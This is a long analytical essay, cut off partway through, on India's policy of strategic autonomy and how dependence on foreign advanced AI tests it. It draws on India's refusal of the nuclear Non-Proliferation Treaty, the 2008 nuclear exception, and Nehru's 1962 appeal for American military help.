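# India's strategic autonomy and advanced AI

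## What strategic autonomy means and what advanced AI asks of it

Strategic autonomy is India's aim of making its own major decisions by avoiding binding commitments and dependence on any one power. Since independence in 1947, Indian governments have stayed out of formal military alliances and rejected treaties that would give India a lower legal rank than others, above all the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They have also relied heavily on stronger countries for weapons, money and protection when they needed to. Advanced artificial intelligence makes that combination harder to sustain, because a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, make the most capable systems, and their governments can restrict who uses them. If one state became a dominant AI state, far enough ahead to set the terms on which others use or build the technology, India would have to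 decide whether to resist those terms or accommodate them.

Part of the answer depends on what strategic autonomy commits India to, and the people who have run its foreign policy disagree about that.

### The term and its neighbours

Shyam Saran, India's foreign secretary (the senior career diplomat in the foreign ministry) from 2004 to 2006, defines strategic autonomy as a state's capacity to take relatively autonomous decisions on matters of vital interest. His definition appears in *India's Strategic Autonomy* (2026), an essay collection from the Indian security research centre NatStrat. The qualifier "relatively" is needed because not every interest is vital, and a government that treated each one as absolute would have no room for diplomacy. Saran's example is from 2005, when India was negotiating a civil nuclear agreement with the United States while dealing with the military regime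 in Myanmar, which Washington wanted to isolate.

D B Venkatesh Varma, another former diplomat, defines the term more narrowly in the same collection, as the will and capacity to act independently on matters of war and peace. His definition would make a foreign "kill switch" in a weapon a central concern but exclude a foreign chatbot in an Indian bank. Most Indian officials now use the phrase in Saran's wider sense, which is the one that covers AI.

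People often use four other terms for strategic autonomy, but each means something different. Non-alignment was the Cold War policy of joining neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. In its first years, for example, India refused to join a military alliance despite American pressure. Saran treats non-alignment as a means to strategic autonomy in one period, which would explain why India kept pursuing autonomy after the Soviet Union collapsed.

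Neutrality means taking no side in a particular conflict. India abstained on United Nations resolutions condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Marie Izuyama notes in *India's Multi-Alignment* that it also bought more Russian oil, so it was hardly keeping its distance. Multi-alignment means working closely with several rival powers at once, issue by issue, without a mutual defence pact. India belongs to both the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, with China and Russia.

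Self-sufficiency, finally, means making at home whatever the country needs. India came close to this with its planned economy during the Cold War. In *Nonalignment Redux* (2012), Ashley Tellis calls that policy of "self-reliance" thinly disguised autarky and blames it for slow growth and military weakness. Kanwal Sibal, also a former foreign secretary, writes in the NatStrat collection that a country's room for independent choice depends on its military, economic and political power. If Tellis is right, then, self-sufficiency can reduce autonomy.

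### From Nehru to Jaishankar

Jawaharlal Nehru set out the idea before independence, in a radio broadcast of September 1946. As head of the interim government, he proposed keeping India away from "the power politics of groups". But Krishnan Srinivasan, another contributor to the NatStrat volume, recalls that in 1948 Nehru instructed Indian delegates abroad to put the country's interests ahead of the merits of a case. Tellis finds the policy firm in rejecting alliance membership but otherwise very flexible. India sought American help against China in 1962 and Soviet protection in 1971, the year it signed a treaty with Moscow. S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, divided India's record into six phases in the *External Affairs Minister's speech at the 4th Ramnath Goenka Lecture* (2019) and labelled the one from 1946 to 1962 "optimistic non-alignment".

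The end of the Cold War removed the two blocs, and India has since come to depend more on trade. Ashok Malik's *India's Strategic Autonomy in Practice* (2026) says that India's economy has grown from about $275 billion in 1991 to about $4 trillion now, and that external trade has risen from the equivalent of 15 per cent of the economy to 45 per cent. A distant dispute may now interrupt India's fuel, minerals or export orders, so its government can no longer stay out of one with little risk.

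Accounts differ on the origin of the phrase "strategic autonomy". Saran says he introduced it around the turn of 2006, to tell an American think-tank delegation that the nuclear agreement would not narrow India's other choices. Sibal traces the concept to French military doctrine of the 1990s. *Address by Dr. Shashi Tharoor, Member of Parliament* dates the phrase to the late 1940s, though that date fits the idea better than the phrase itself.

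*Nonalignment 2.0*, a seventy-page paper released by a group of Indian strategists in February 2012, is the fullest attempt to set out the idea of strategic autonomy in writing. The group had the approval of senior security officials and, as Carnegie Endowment (2012) described the project, proposed a new version of non-alignment to enhance strategic autonomy. The Hindu reported that the paper explicitly sought to secure the maximum space for India's own economic growth, and that Shivshankar Menon, then national security adviser, commended its overall thrust. Menon's praise did not make the paper government policy, and even the group's members did not all endorse every line.

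Tellis admired the paper's analysis of India's surroundings but thought its central recommendation dangerous. He argued in RealClearWorld (2012) that the paper confused ends and means. Every state wants to make its own decisions, so that wish alone is not a reason to avoid alignment, and a country with China on its northern border may protect its freedom better by choosing partners than by avoiding sharp choices. Tellis wanted close preferential partnerships, especially with the United States. The same disagreement applies to AI, where a close tie to the leading supplier may increase both India's capability and its exposure.

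Narendra Modi's government, in office since 2014, dropped Nehru's vocabulary. Jaishankar prefers "multi-alignment", which his 2020 book *The India Way* presented as more energetic and participative than the older habit of abstention. In Izuyama's account, he conceded that it might look opportunistic. Critics call it fence-sitting. Business Today (2025) reported Jaishankar's reply that whoever climbs down from the fence lands on somebody else's land. The policy itself may have changed less than the vocabulary. The political scientist Ian Hall, whom Izuyama credits with popularising the term, found that multi-alignment had been a consensus among India's foreign policy elite for at least a decade before Modi. CIDOB (2025), a research centre in Barcelona, also sees more continuity than change. In *Understanding India's Evolving Policy of Strategic Autonomy*, Nishant Rajeev (2025) cautions against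 treating the policy as a fixed trait, because it has shifted with India's surroundings.

### A label for a practice

No official text sets out strategic autonomy as a doctrine by defining it and binding the government to it. Izuyama searched the foreign ministry's annual reports and policy documents and found no official use of "multi-alignment". "Strategic autonomy" appears occasionally, and the 2018–19 report placed it at the "core" of India's engagement with the major powers. The government ranked it lower in February 2026, in a written answer to an opposition member who asked whether the policy was sending conflicting signals. According to The Pioneer's *Foreign policy responded to multipolar world*, the minister called it "an important strand" of a foreign policy guided by national interest.

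A written security strategy has not filled the gap either. ThePrint reported that the armed forces' joint staff prepared a draft in 2007 that never received cabinet committee approval. Sumit Kumar Singh (2025) reported in *Comprehensive security doctrine on its final leg* that officials expected to complete a first national strategy by December 2025, though the National Security Council still had to approve it. Karthik Nachiappan (2026) still described that strategy as "evolving" that August in *India's National Security Strategy*.

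So strategic autonomy is best treated as a label for a practice. The label gives ministers useful freedom but is a poor guide to what they will do, and Varma complains that officials often use it to avoid difficult options. Ministers kept using it, for example, while India's purchases of Russian oil changed substantially. Discounted Russian crude at one stage made up close to two-fifths of India's oil imports, and the share then fell as American tariffs and Western sanctions tightened. In February 2026, as Washington was announcing that India had agreed to stop buying, Jaishankar told an audience in Munich that India remained "very much wedded" to strategic autonomy, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India Wedded to Strategic Autonomy*.

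Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, comes closer than most writers on strategic autonomy to offering rules that can be checked. In the NatStrat collection, he proposes that no single external partner should dominate any critical domain, with only limited and temporary exceptions, and that no outsider should hold a veto over India's core economic and digital choices. Advanced AI is a hard case for both rules.

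### What advanced AI adds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its makers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, which takes enormous computing power, or compute. Most of that work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. A GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour, is the usual unit for measuring and pricing compute.

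Most frontier models stay on their makers' servers. A hospital in Chennai that uses one sends each request over the internet, and the company, or the government that regulates it, can cut off the hospital's access. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the maker's permission. The hospital could keep its copy through a diplomatic crisis, but it would still need chips to run it and would have no right to the next version. Export controls, which are government rules on which foreigners may obtain a technology, can apply to the chips or to model access. Washington used them to restrict model access in June 2026. According to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), the restriction lent weight to a warning of "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan of the Indian model-maker Sarvam AI.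 The technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani represents the rival view, having championed India as the world's capital of AI applications.

At the end of 2026, American companies make the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones, which are some months behind. India is well behind in building models but much stronger in using them. Its state-backed developers tend to aim for low cost and local needs. The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) covered the June launch of Varya, a video model of 14 billion parameters whose maker promised 211 seconds of footage for 100 rupees. Varya is a real product, but it does not replace a frontier model. Many Indian companies build on foreign models. *India's path to AI autonomy* (Mohamed Elbashir and Desikachari, 2025) listed Flipkart and several other consumer apps as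 users of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, and counted such use as a step towards autonomy. (Elbashir works for Meta.) Chips are even scarcer. At the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, panellist Sunil Gupta named the lack of abundant GPUs as India's principal bottleneck, according to Digital Watch's *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale* (2026).

Advanced AI models are harder to replace than oil. A refinery can replace much of its Russian crude with crude from the Gulf, at a price. A user cut off from the best American models has few comparable ones to switch to, and the most obvious alternative comes from China, India's main military rival. The gap may also widen. Vijay Kumar Saraswat (2026), who sits on the government's policy body NITI Aayog, argues in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that early leads in data, chips, cloud services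 and talent reinforce themselves. He recommends "selective autonomy", which means building in the fields that matter most and cooperating in the rest. Urvashi Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, would likewise give up the race for the most advanced model and concentrate on useful applications and on managing dependence.

The government has settled on something similar. On 4 August 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in the electronics and information technology ministry, said that "sovereign" has a particular context and that for India "the appropriate term would be strategic autonomy". According to Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026), he asked for enough domestic capability in key parts of the AI system, no overdependence on any single source or location, and firm integration into trusted and verified global supply chains.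 He also wanted India to become indispensable to the global AI value chain.

This is less demanding than sovereign AI, which usually means systems or infrastructure that a country controls itself. Krishnan did not ask India to own every layer, but the change of wording may not mean much. In February he had told NDTV that India needed "sovereign capacity" in building models for some areas, and that he had considered and rejected advice to rely on open-source ones. In July, talking about cyber threats, he saw "no other option but to build domestic capacity", in the words of The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). Three weeks after the August speech, the vice president launched a "sovereign AI stack" from an Indian company and tied sovereign capabilities to strategic autonomy, according to exchange4media's *'Gnani Artha' launched; AI will open new avenues of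 employment*. Specialists still disagreed in December, when Prokerala's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* described a roundtable debating whether a foreign service can count as sovereign if India controls how it runs. A former foreign secretary, Nirupama Rao, would replace autonomy with "strategic agency", as IANS's *India must build 'strategic agency' in AI, not just autonomy* (2026) reported.

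Two of Krishnan's requirements are in tension. Avoiding a single source means keeping many suppliers, while a "trusted" supply chain excludes some, and in advanced AI the trusted suppliers are mostly American or rely on American technology. Malik openly accepts this, saying that India's comfort in AI and chips lies with American partners. He would give Washington trade concessions to protect those partnerships from politics. That may be a sensible bargain, but it is hard to reconcile with Akbaruddin's rule about a single dominant partner.

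### Telling resistance from accommodation

Because "strategic autonomy" can describe both refusing a power and courting it, India's actions are better evidence of its policy than its speeches. Resistance means refusing the dominant state's terms, or building and buying what India needs to escape them. Accommodation means accepting those terms in return for access, money or security. Hedging means accepting some of the terms while keeping alternatives in case the relationship fails. Five kinds of action leave a public record.

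| Act | Resistance | Accommodation | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Joins a pact meant to limit the dominant state | Takes on a binding duty the dominant state wants | Signs a non-binding text, or joins rival groups as well |
| Refusing | Rejects the terms and bears the cost | Turns away a rival's offer at the dominant state's request | Rejects one clause and accepts the rest |
| Building | Replaces the dominant state's product | Drops a domestic project in exchange for access | Keeps a working fallback while still using the foreign product |
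| Buying | Moves purchases to escape the dominant state's control | Drops other suppliers under pressure | Splits purchases among rivals |
| Hosting | Bars the dominant state's facilities, or convenes talks on rival rules | Hosts its facilities under its legal control | Hosts several countries' facilities under Indian law |

Older cases show the difference between resistance, accommodation and hedging. India resisted by staying outside the NPT. Suhasini Haidar, diplomatic editor of The Hindu, recalls in the NatStrat collection that India ended its oil imports from Iran and Venezuela under American pressure. That was accommodation, however ministers described it. India hedged by buying Russian crude while deepening defence ties with Washington.

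Building AI models is the hardest act to classify. India has reasons to fund its own models that have nothing to do with any foreign power, such as jobs and the poor coverage of Indian languages, and a model trained in India on American chips reduces dependence on foreign models but not on foreign chips. Timing helps to separate the motives. A project that India was already funding before a threat is little evidence of resistance, while one that it starts or enlarges after a cut-off, in place of something cheaper, is much stronger evidence. Even then, the project is a fallback only if Indian users could switch to it when the foreign service stopped.

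## Refusing the nuclear treaty and winning an exception

India refused to sign the NPT in 1968 and went on to build and test nuclear weapons. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with it anyway. Those forty years are the fullest record of how India responds when stronger states write a rule that ranks it below them. Secret Indian papers from 1968 also make it possible to compare the government's public and private reasons for refusing.

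### The bargain and its cut-off date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives different duties to two classes of member. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help states without them to make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They must also accept safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear energy and promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. All members agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

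The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China first tested in October 1964, so it qualified along with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. India had not tested by the cutoff, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and no later test could change that. Any amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so each of the five can block a change that would admit a sixth.

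*NPT and Security Assurances*, a top-secret note from the diplomat M. A. Husain (1968) to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, listed India's four public objections to the draft treaty. India argued that the draft did nothing about "vertical proliferation", the growth of existing arsenals, and had no purposeful link to disarmament. It also argued that the treaty would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy and put only states without nuclear weapons under inspection.

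Much of the quarrel over peaceful uses concerned nuclear explosions for civil purposes. The treaty barred members without nuclear weapons from developing such explosives and promised them the benefits of other countries' explosions at low cost. In *NPT@50*, a study of the 1968 papers, the New Delhi defence research institute IDSA reports that Indian delegates dismissed an American offer to sell these explosions as a service, calling it "atomic apartheid".

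### A guarantee sought and a treaty declined

China's test alarmed India because India had lost a border war to China only two years earlier. Lal Bahadur Shastri, prime minister from 1964 to 1966, tentatively began looking into conducting an underground nuclear explosion (Jaswant Singh, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, 1998). In April 1967 India also sent L. K. Jha, secretary to the prime minister, to ask the Soviet, American and British governments for a guarantee against nuclear attack. They preferred to give assurances through the UN Security Council, and only to countries that signed the NPT.

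Andrew Kennedy argues in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* that India sought and received implicit support against China from both superpowers in the 1960s and 1970s, which made acquiring a bomb less pressing. India did not have to sign anything to get this support, which suited a government that wanted no alliance, but neither superpower was obliged to come to India's aid.

In April 1968 Husain advised refusing the treaty without disturbing that support. He said Indian delegates should not lead the opposition, canvass for votes or propose amendments, because the superpowers wanted the treaty finished by the summer. They should mention the Chinese threat without overplaying it. If China looked like the main reason for refusing, the nuclear powers might remove that reason by offering better assurances. Husain also advised against voting down the Security Council assurances that India was publicly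 criticising, in case China ever did threaten an attack. He acknowledged that India's leading argument, the complaint about vertical proliferation, was "purely tactical", since most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states.

A committee of senior officials kept the argument anyway. *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers* (Husain, 1968) records that the committee wanted delegates to vote for any improvement in the disarmament terms and then explain that it did not go far enough. P. N. Haksar, Gandhi's secretary, ordered delegates to do this in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968), adding that it was "safe to predict" that the proposals would fall short. He also changed one planned vote against the assurances to an abstention. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and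 India was among the 21 countries that abstained.

Haksar treated equality as more than a pretext. His instructions began with India's interests, but he cited as a precedent India's refusal to sign the post-war peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory". He also denied that India was simply keeping "so-called options open", although refusing the nuclear treaty did keep the option open. He wrote that India, as a sovereign state, had as much right to nuclear weapons as anybody, but that having them was neither necessary nor desirable.

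### The 1974 test and the suppliers' reply

India used the option on 18 May 1974, when it exploded a plutonium device at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Six years earlier Husain had told the prime minister that the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable". The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. India was not a party to the NPT, so the test did not violate it, but Canada regarded the test as a breach of trust and ended nuclear cooperation.

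The exporters decided that the treaty alone could not stop a non-member from buying civil equipment and using it for a bomb. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common conditions for nuclear exports. The condition that hurt India most, adopted in 1992, limited members' sales of reactors and fuel to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, with an exemption for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India could not accept such safeguards and keep a weapons programme.

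The Americans had already applied the same condition to Tarapur, a power station north of Mumbai. General Electric had built its two reactors, which ran on enriched uranium, and under a 1963 agreement the United States was to supply their fuel for thirty years. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities a condition of export. India refused, arguing that Washington could not rewrite an existing contract. President Jimmy Carter secured one more fuel shipment in 1980 despite opposition in Congress, and then supply stopped. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan and Indira Gandhi agreed that France, which had not signed the NPT either, would supply the fuel instead.

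The cut-off did less damage than it might have because Tarapur kept running, though this required a second supplier and American consent to use it. The wider effects lasted longer. India's engineers had to develop reactors largely on their own, limited domestic uranium held back the power programme, and foreign governments later also withheld supercomputers and rocket engines.

### The test ban and the tests of 1998

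India did not test again for 24 years, but it did not give up the bomb. Kennedy dates its de facto arsenal to the late 1980s, when Soviet support was fading and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's diplomacy had failed, including his 1988 proposal to eliminate all nuclear weapons in stages.

The rules then tightened. In 1995, when the NPT's first 25 years were up, its members extended it indefinitely rather than letting it lapse or making it subject to further renewal. The following year negotiators in Geneva completed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have left the five recognised powers with their arsenals and the data from more than 2,000 tests. India had called for an end to testing in 1954, but it now refused to sign and blocked consensus on the text. For the first time in such talks, it openly gave national security as a reason.

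India objected most strongly to a clause under which the treaty could take effect only after 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. Singh called this coercive and a violation of the international law on treaties. The legal point is doubtful, because the clause created no duty for India unless India joined. But the clause did make India publicly responsible for holding up everyone else's treaty. It is also doubtful that a better text would have changed India's answer. An interviewee in Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology* thought that India could have won a statement on eventual disarmament if it had tried harder, but that it "had no intention of going along".

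India tested three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan conducted its own tests on 28 and 30 May. An American law required sanctions on any new nuclear tester, so the United States ended most aid, arms sales and government credit to India and opposed World Bank loans to it except for humanitarian purposes. Japan suspended new loans. The Security Council condemned both countries and urged them to join the NPT. India's economy could bear the sanctions. The State Bank of India raised about $4.2 billion that August by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. President George W. Bush lifted most of the American measures in September 2001.

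Singh, then senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, published the government's defence in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* that autumn. He argued that most of the industrial world lived under nuclear protection. Europe and the former Soviet Union had it through their security ties to four nuclear powers, and the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia had it through the United States, but southern Asia and Africa were left out. He added that China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme and that the United States had been unwilling or unable to stop it. He saw no reason why deterrence should work in the West but fail in India. Singh would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all, and he called the existing arrangement "nuclear apartheid", close to the phrase Indian delegates had used thirty years before.

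According to the same article, India would keep to a voluntary moratorium on testing and was willing to move towards making it legally binding. It would also agree with any country not to use nuclear weapons first, and it would join talks on a treaty to stop producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that weapons need. Singh then spent two years in talks with Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state. In a chapter published by Brookings (2016), Talbott wrote that the tests grew out of long-festering differences over the rules. Washington wanted India to sign the test ban, among other things. India kept its moratorium and tightened its export controls but did not sign.

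### What India gave in 2008 and what it kept

The Bush administration stopped asking India to sign nuclear treaties. It wanted India as a partner while China's power grew, and the ban on nuclear trade stood in the way. In July 2005, Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to change its own law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules so that India could buy civil nuclear technology. Congress changed the law in 2006, and the two governments finished the text of their agreement in 2007.

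The politics were harder in Delhi, where Communist parties that kept Singh's coalition in office thought the agreement would tie India's foreign policy to Washington. They withdrew their support in July 2008, but the government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement in August. On 6 September the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, waived their full-safeguards condition for India after the United States heavily lobbied doubtful members. The US Congress gave its final approval in October.

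| Subject | What India gave | What India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Put 14 of 22, operating or under construction, on the civil side | Held eight back for military use if it chose |
| Future reactors | Agreed to safeguard those it labels civil | The right to decide the label |
| Inspections | Permanent IAEA safeguards on the civil side | No inspection of weapons plants, fast breeder reactors or existing plutonium stocks |
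| Testing | Repeated its voluntary moratorium | No treaty obligation against testing |
| Fissile material | Supported talks on a treaty to end production | No limit on production in the meantime |
| Exports | Adopted the suppliers' guidelines for its own sales | No seat in the group that writes them |
| Legal rank | Remained outside the NPT's five recognised powers | Never accepted non-nuclear-weapon status |

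India's moratorium on nuclear testing is only partly voluntary, because American law requires the president to end nuclear cooperation if India tests. Either side can also terminate the agreement on a year's notice. With Tarapur in mind, India accepted permanent inspections in return for an American commitment to help it build a strategic fuel reserve and look for other suppliers if deliveries stopped. These measures would soften a cut-off but could not prevent one. India also made a concession outside the agreement when it voted with the United States against Iran at the IAEA in September 2005, two months after the joint announcement. Indian critics said the vote was part of the deal, though the government denied it.

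Compared with the sanctions era, this was still a very good settlement for India. India opened the plants it wanted for electricity anyway to inspection and kept the ones it needed for weapons closed. The eight unsafeguarded reactors could in principle make plutonium, and imported uranium freed domestic ore for military use. Opponents of non-proliferation exceptions objected to this at the time, and the agreement does not resolve their objection.

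### The reactors that did not follow

American supporters had promoted the agreement partly as a way to increase US exports. India gained access to uranium from countries including Kazakhstan, Canada and Russia, which eased a serious fuel shortage, but it did not get the American reactors. Arms Control Association's *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*, a review of Dinshaw Mistry's history of the agreement, noted that more than nine years after the 2005 announcement, much of the expected trade had not yet happened.

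One large reason was the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, which Parliament passed in 2010, while the country was again angry about the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal. Most countries hold only the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident. The Indian act also made the operator liable, up to 15 billion rupees for a large reactor, but let it recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes the suppliers' exposure as open-ended and a key reason foreign companies were reluctant to enter the market. The law did not stop Russia from continuing to build reactors at Kudankulam in the far south, and it was not the only obstacle for other suppliers. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and French and American designs were expensive.

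India removed the clause in December 2025, when Parliament replaced the 2010 act and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 with a single law, the SHANTI Act. According to the *Bill Summary* by PRS India, a legislative research group in Delhi, the bill ended the right to recover from suppliers for defective equipment and set operators' liability at between 1 billion and 30 billion rupees, depending on the reactor's size. Operators can still recover where a contract provides for it or where someone caused the damage deliberately. The Wire criticised the change and another clause that keeps accident claims out of the civil courts. The argument has reached the Supreme Court. Sam reported in *Parliament's Liability Cap Does Not Bar Courts From Granting Fair Compensation* that the court asked the government whether constitutional courts may still award fair compensation above the limits.

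The new law has led to negotiations but not yet to a foreign reactor. On 23 July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences because it was still drafting the rules, according to Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). It published the draft in August, and The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026) reported that the American nuclear industry was preparing a long response. The Pioneer's *Naveen Jindal Group in nuclear talks with US, French firms* (2026) described an Indian conglomerate's plans for 18 gigawatts of capacity, with possible suppliers including Westinghouse and the French company EDF. In late September EDF was still discussing a "proposed" deployment with the power ministry and asking for an order large enough to justify local factories, according to Prokerala's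 *India, France double down on power sector cooperation* (2026). India then had 24 working reactors with a total capacity of 8.78 gigawatts and aimed to reach 100 gigawatts by 2047.

Even this more welcoming law leaves India with considerable control. Companies incorporated abroad cannot hold a licence. Sahdev and Das (2026) note in *India opened the reactor, not the fuel* that the state keeps enrichment and reprocessing, the two steps most closely tied to weapons. World Nuclear News reported in *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) that, under the draft rules, a foreign design must already be operating somewhere and must not "adversely affect the interest of India", wording that gives officials wide discretion.

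India has got most of what it wanted from the 2008 agreement, above all fuel and an end to nuclear isolation, while American reactor makers have waited eighteen years for orders. India does not seem to have planned this, since its government spent years trying to reassure suppliers. But the United States did not withdraw the exception when the orders didn't come, which suggests that it valued the partnership more than the sales.

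### Principle, security or status

Indian governments have always said that they object to unequal rules, and their treaty record gives this claim some support. India was an original party to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, both of which apply the same rules to all members. It declared a chemical stockpile under the second and had destroyed it by 2009, so it will evidently give up a class of weapon when all members must do the same. The 1968 papers give the claim much less support. They show that officials decided in advance that no likely improvement to the nuclear treaty would be enough, and kept using an argument that their own negotiator thought unconvincing. IDSA concludes that the idealism masked a pursuit of national interest. The 2008 outcome also supports that conclusion, because India accepted an exception for itself instead of seeking terms that Pakistan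 could use too, and left the two-class treaty in place for everyone else.

Security explains the timing better. India first worked on a nuclear explosion after China's test, developed its arsenal as Soviet backing faded, and conducted the 1998 tests after years of evidence that China was helping Pakistan. Kennedy uses the loss of outside support to explain why India went further in the 1990s, and does not think the election of the pro-bomb Bharatiya Janata Party is a sufficient explanation by itself. Some evidence does not fit the security explanation either. India's first test came ten years after China's, and three years after the treaty with Moscow had strengthened its protection. Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, argued that by 1998 India was safer than it had been a decade earlier because relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved, though it did not include Pakistan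 in that list. And if India had wanted only protection in 1968, Husain would have had no reason to worry about the nuclear powers offering more of it.

Those who stress status point to the 1998 nuclear tests and what followed. Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus on security and a widespread public desire for international recognition. In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although the waiver already let it trade, and China has led the opposition to its membership. But bargaining for status is a weak explanation for the original refusal. A country that is bargaining states its terms, and Indian delegates in 1968 had orders to propose no amendments. Nobody offered India an exception for decades afterwards. George Perkovich's history of the programme, reviewed in Issues in Science and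 Technology's *Nuclear Weapons*, finds that the main influences on Indian policy were present from the beginning. A constant wish for recognition cannot explain why India tested in 1998 rather than 1988.

Security, broadly meaning Indian control over the country's means of defence, explains most of what India did before 1998. Status mattered more in the later settlement, which gave India much of the treatment of a recognised nuclear power without the title. Principle seems mainly to have limited what India could accept. Indian governments had denounced the treaty as discriminatory for decades, and none could have signed it and survived, so American negotiators had to find a route that did not require a signature.

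### The pattern

India went from refusing the treaty to winning an exception in four steps. It refused to accept a lower legal rank, but took care not to obstruct the states that had written the treaty. It kept the option of building nuclear weapons, which the treaty would have removed, and developed it slowly. It lost fuel, technology and credit as a result, and looked for other suppliers to reduce the losses. Then it accepted an exception negotiated with the United States, the strongest state, which persuaded the others to agree. The refusal can be called resistance, but the 2008 settlement was closer to hedging, because India accepted inspections and a testing moratorium that would be damaging to break, while keeping its weapons plants outside inspection.

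India needed more than refusing the treaty and enduring sanctions to win its exception. Pakistan also stayed outside the NPT, tested in 1998 and lived with sanctions, yet Washington turned down its request for a similar agreement. Pakistan had a record of selling nuclear technology abroad, and the United States had no comparable plan to use it as a counterweight to China. India's exception depended on an American need that did not exist in 1968 and that India had done little to create. It also depended on India's nuclear option remaining useful for decades, which is easier to assume of a plutonium stockpile than of an AI model.

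## Relying on great powers without joining an alliance

India has never signed a mutual defence pact, a treaty that obliges each side to help fight if the other is attacked. The United States arranged India's nuclear exception in 2008 without any obligation to protect India. But India has turned to stronger countries in most of its serious crises since 1962, and they have usually wanted something in return.

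### The appeal of November 1962

China attacked across the disputed Himalayan border on 20 October 1962. Nine days later Nehru asked Washington for weapons, India's first direct appeal for military help since independence, according to Realtime1960s' *Indian Prime Minister Requests Urgent Military Assistance from U.S*. American planes were soon delivering small arms. By 19 November India's defences in the north-east had collapsed, and Nehru wrote to President John F. Kennedy twice in one day. He first thanked Kennedy for the arms, in a letter that History in Pieces reproduces from the Kennedy Library. He then asked for at least 12 squadrons of supersonic fighters, explaining that India had "no modern radar cover", as NDTV quotes him. He wanted Americans to fly the fighters and run the radar until Indians had learned to, and he also asked for two squadrons of bombers. Bruce Riedel, a former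 CIA analyst, estimated that the whole request came to about 350 combat aircraft and at least 10,000 personnel, Dawn reported.

Nehru was asking the United States to fight an air war over India, and he offered no treaty in return. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*, sent the same day, was cautious. Officials wanted a team to assess what India needed, though they let urgent supplies go ahead. China declared a ceasefire on 21 November and soon began to withdraw, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to send the fighters.

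The United States and Britain then agreed on $120 million of emergency military aid. They also pressed Nehru to negotiate with Pakistan over Kashmir. He agreed, but six rounds of talks had failed by May 1963. India let American U-2 spy planes photograph the Chinese border and later use an airfield at Charbatia, in eastern India. The military aid lasted less than three years, because the United States suspended arms supplies to both India and Pakistan when they went to war in September 1965.

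Indian leaders said little about how much help Nehru had asked for. Shastri, his successor, told Parliament that Nehru had never requested an American aircraft carrier and had always held that Indians must resist China themselves, with help from friends. DailyO reprints the statement. The letter in which Nehru asked for American squadrons stayed secret for decades.

### Wheat a few months at a time

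India was short of food as well as weapons. Since 1956 it had bought surplus American wheat under the PL-480 programme, paying in rupees and so saving its scarce dollars. The cheap wheat also made it easier for the government to neglect Indian farming. The monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and in the second year India imported more than 10 million tonnes of grain, most of it American.

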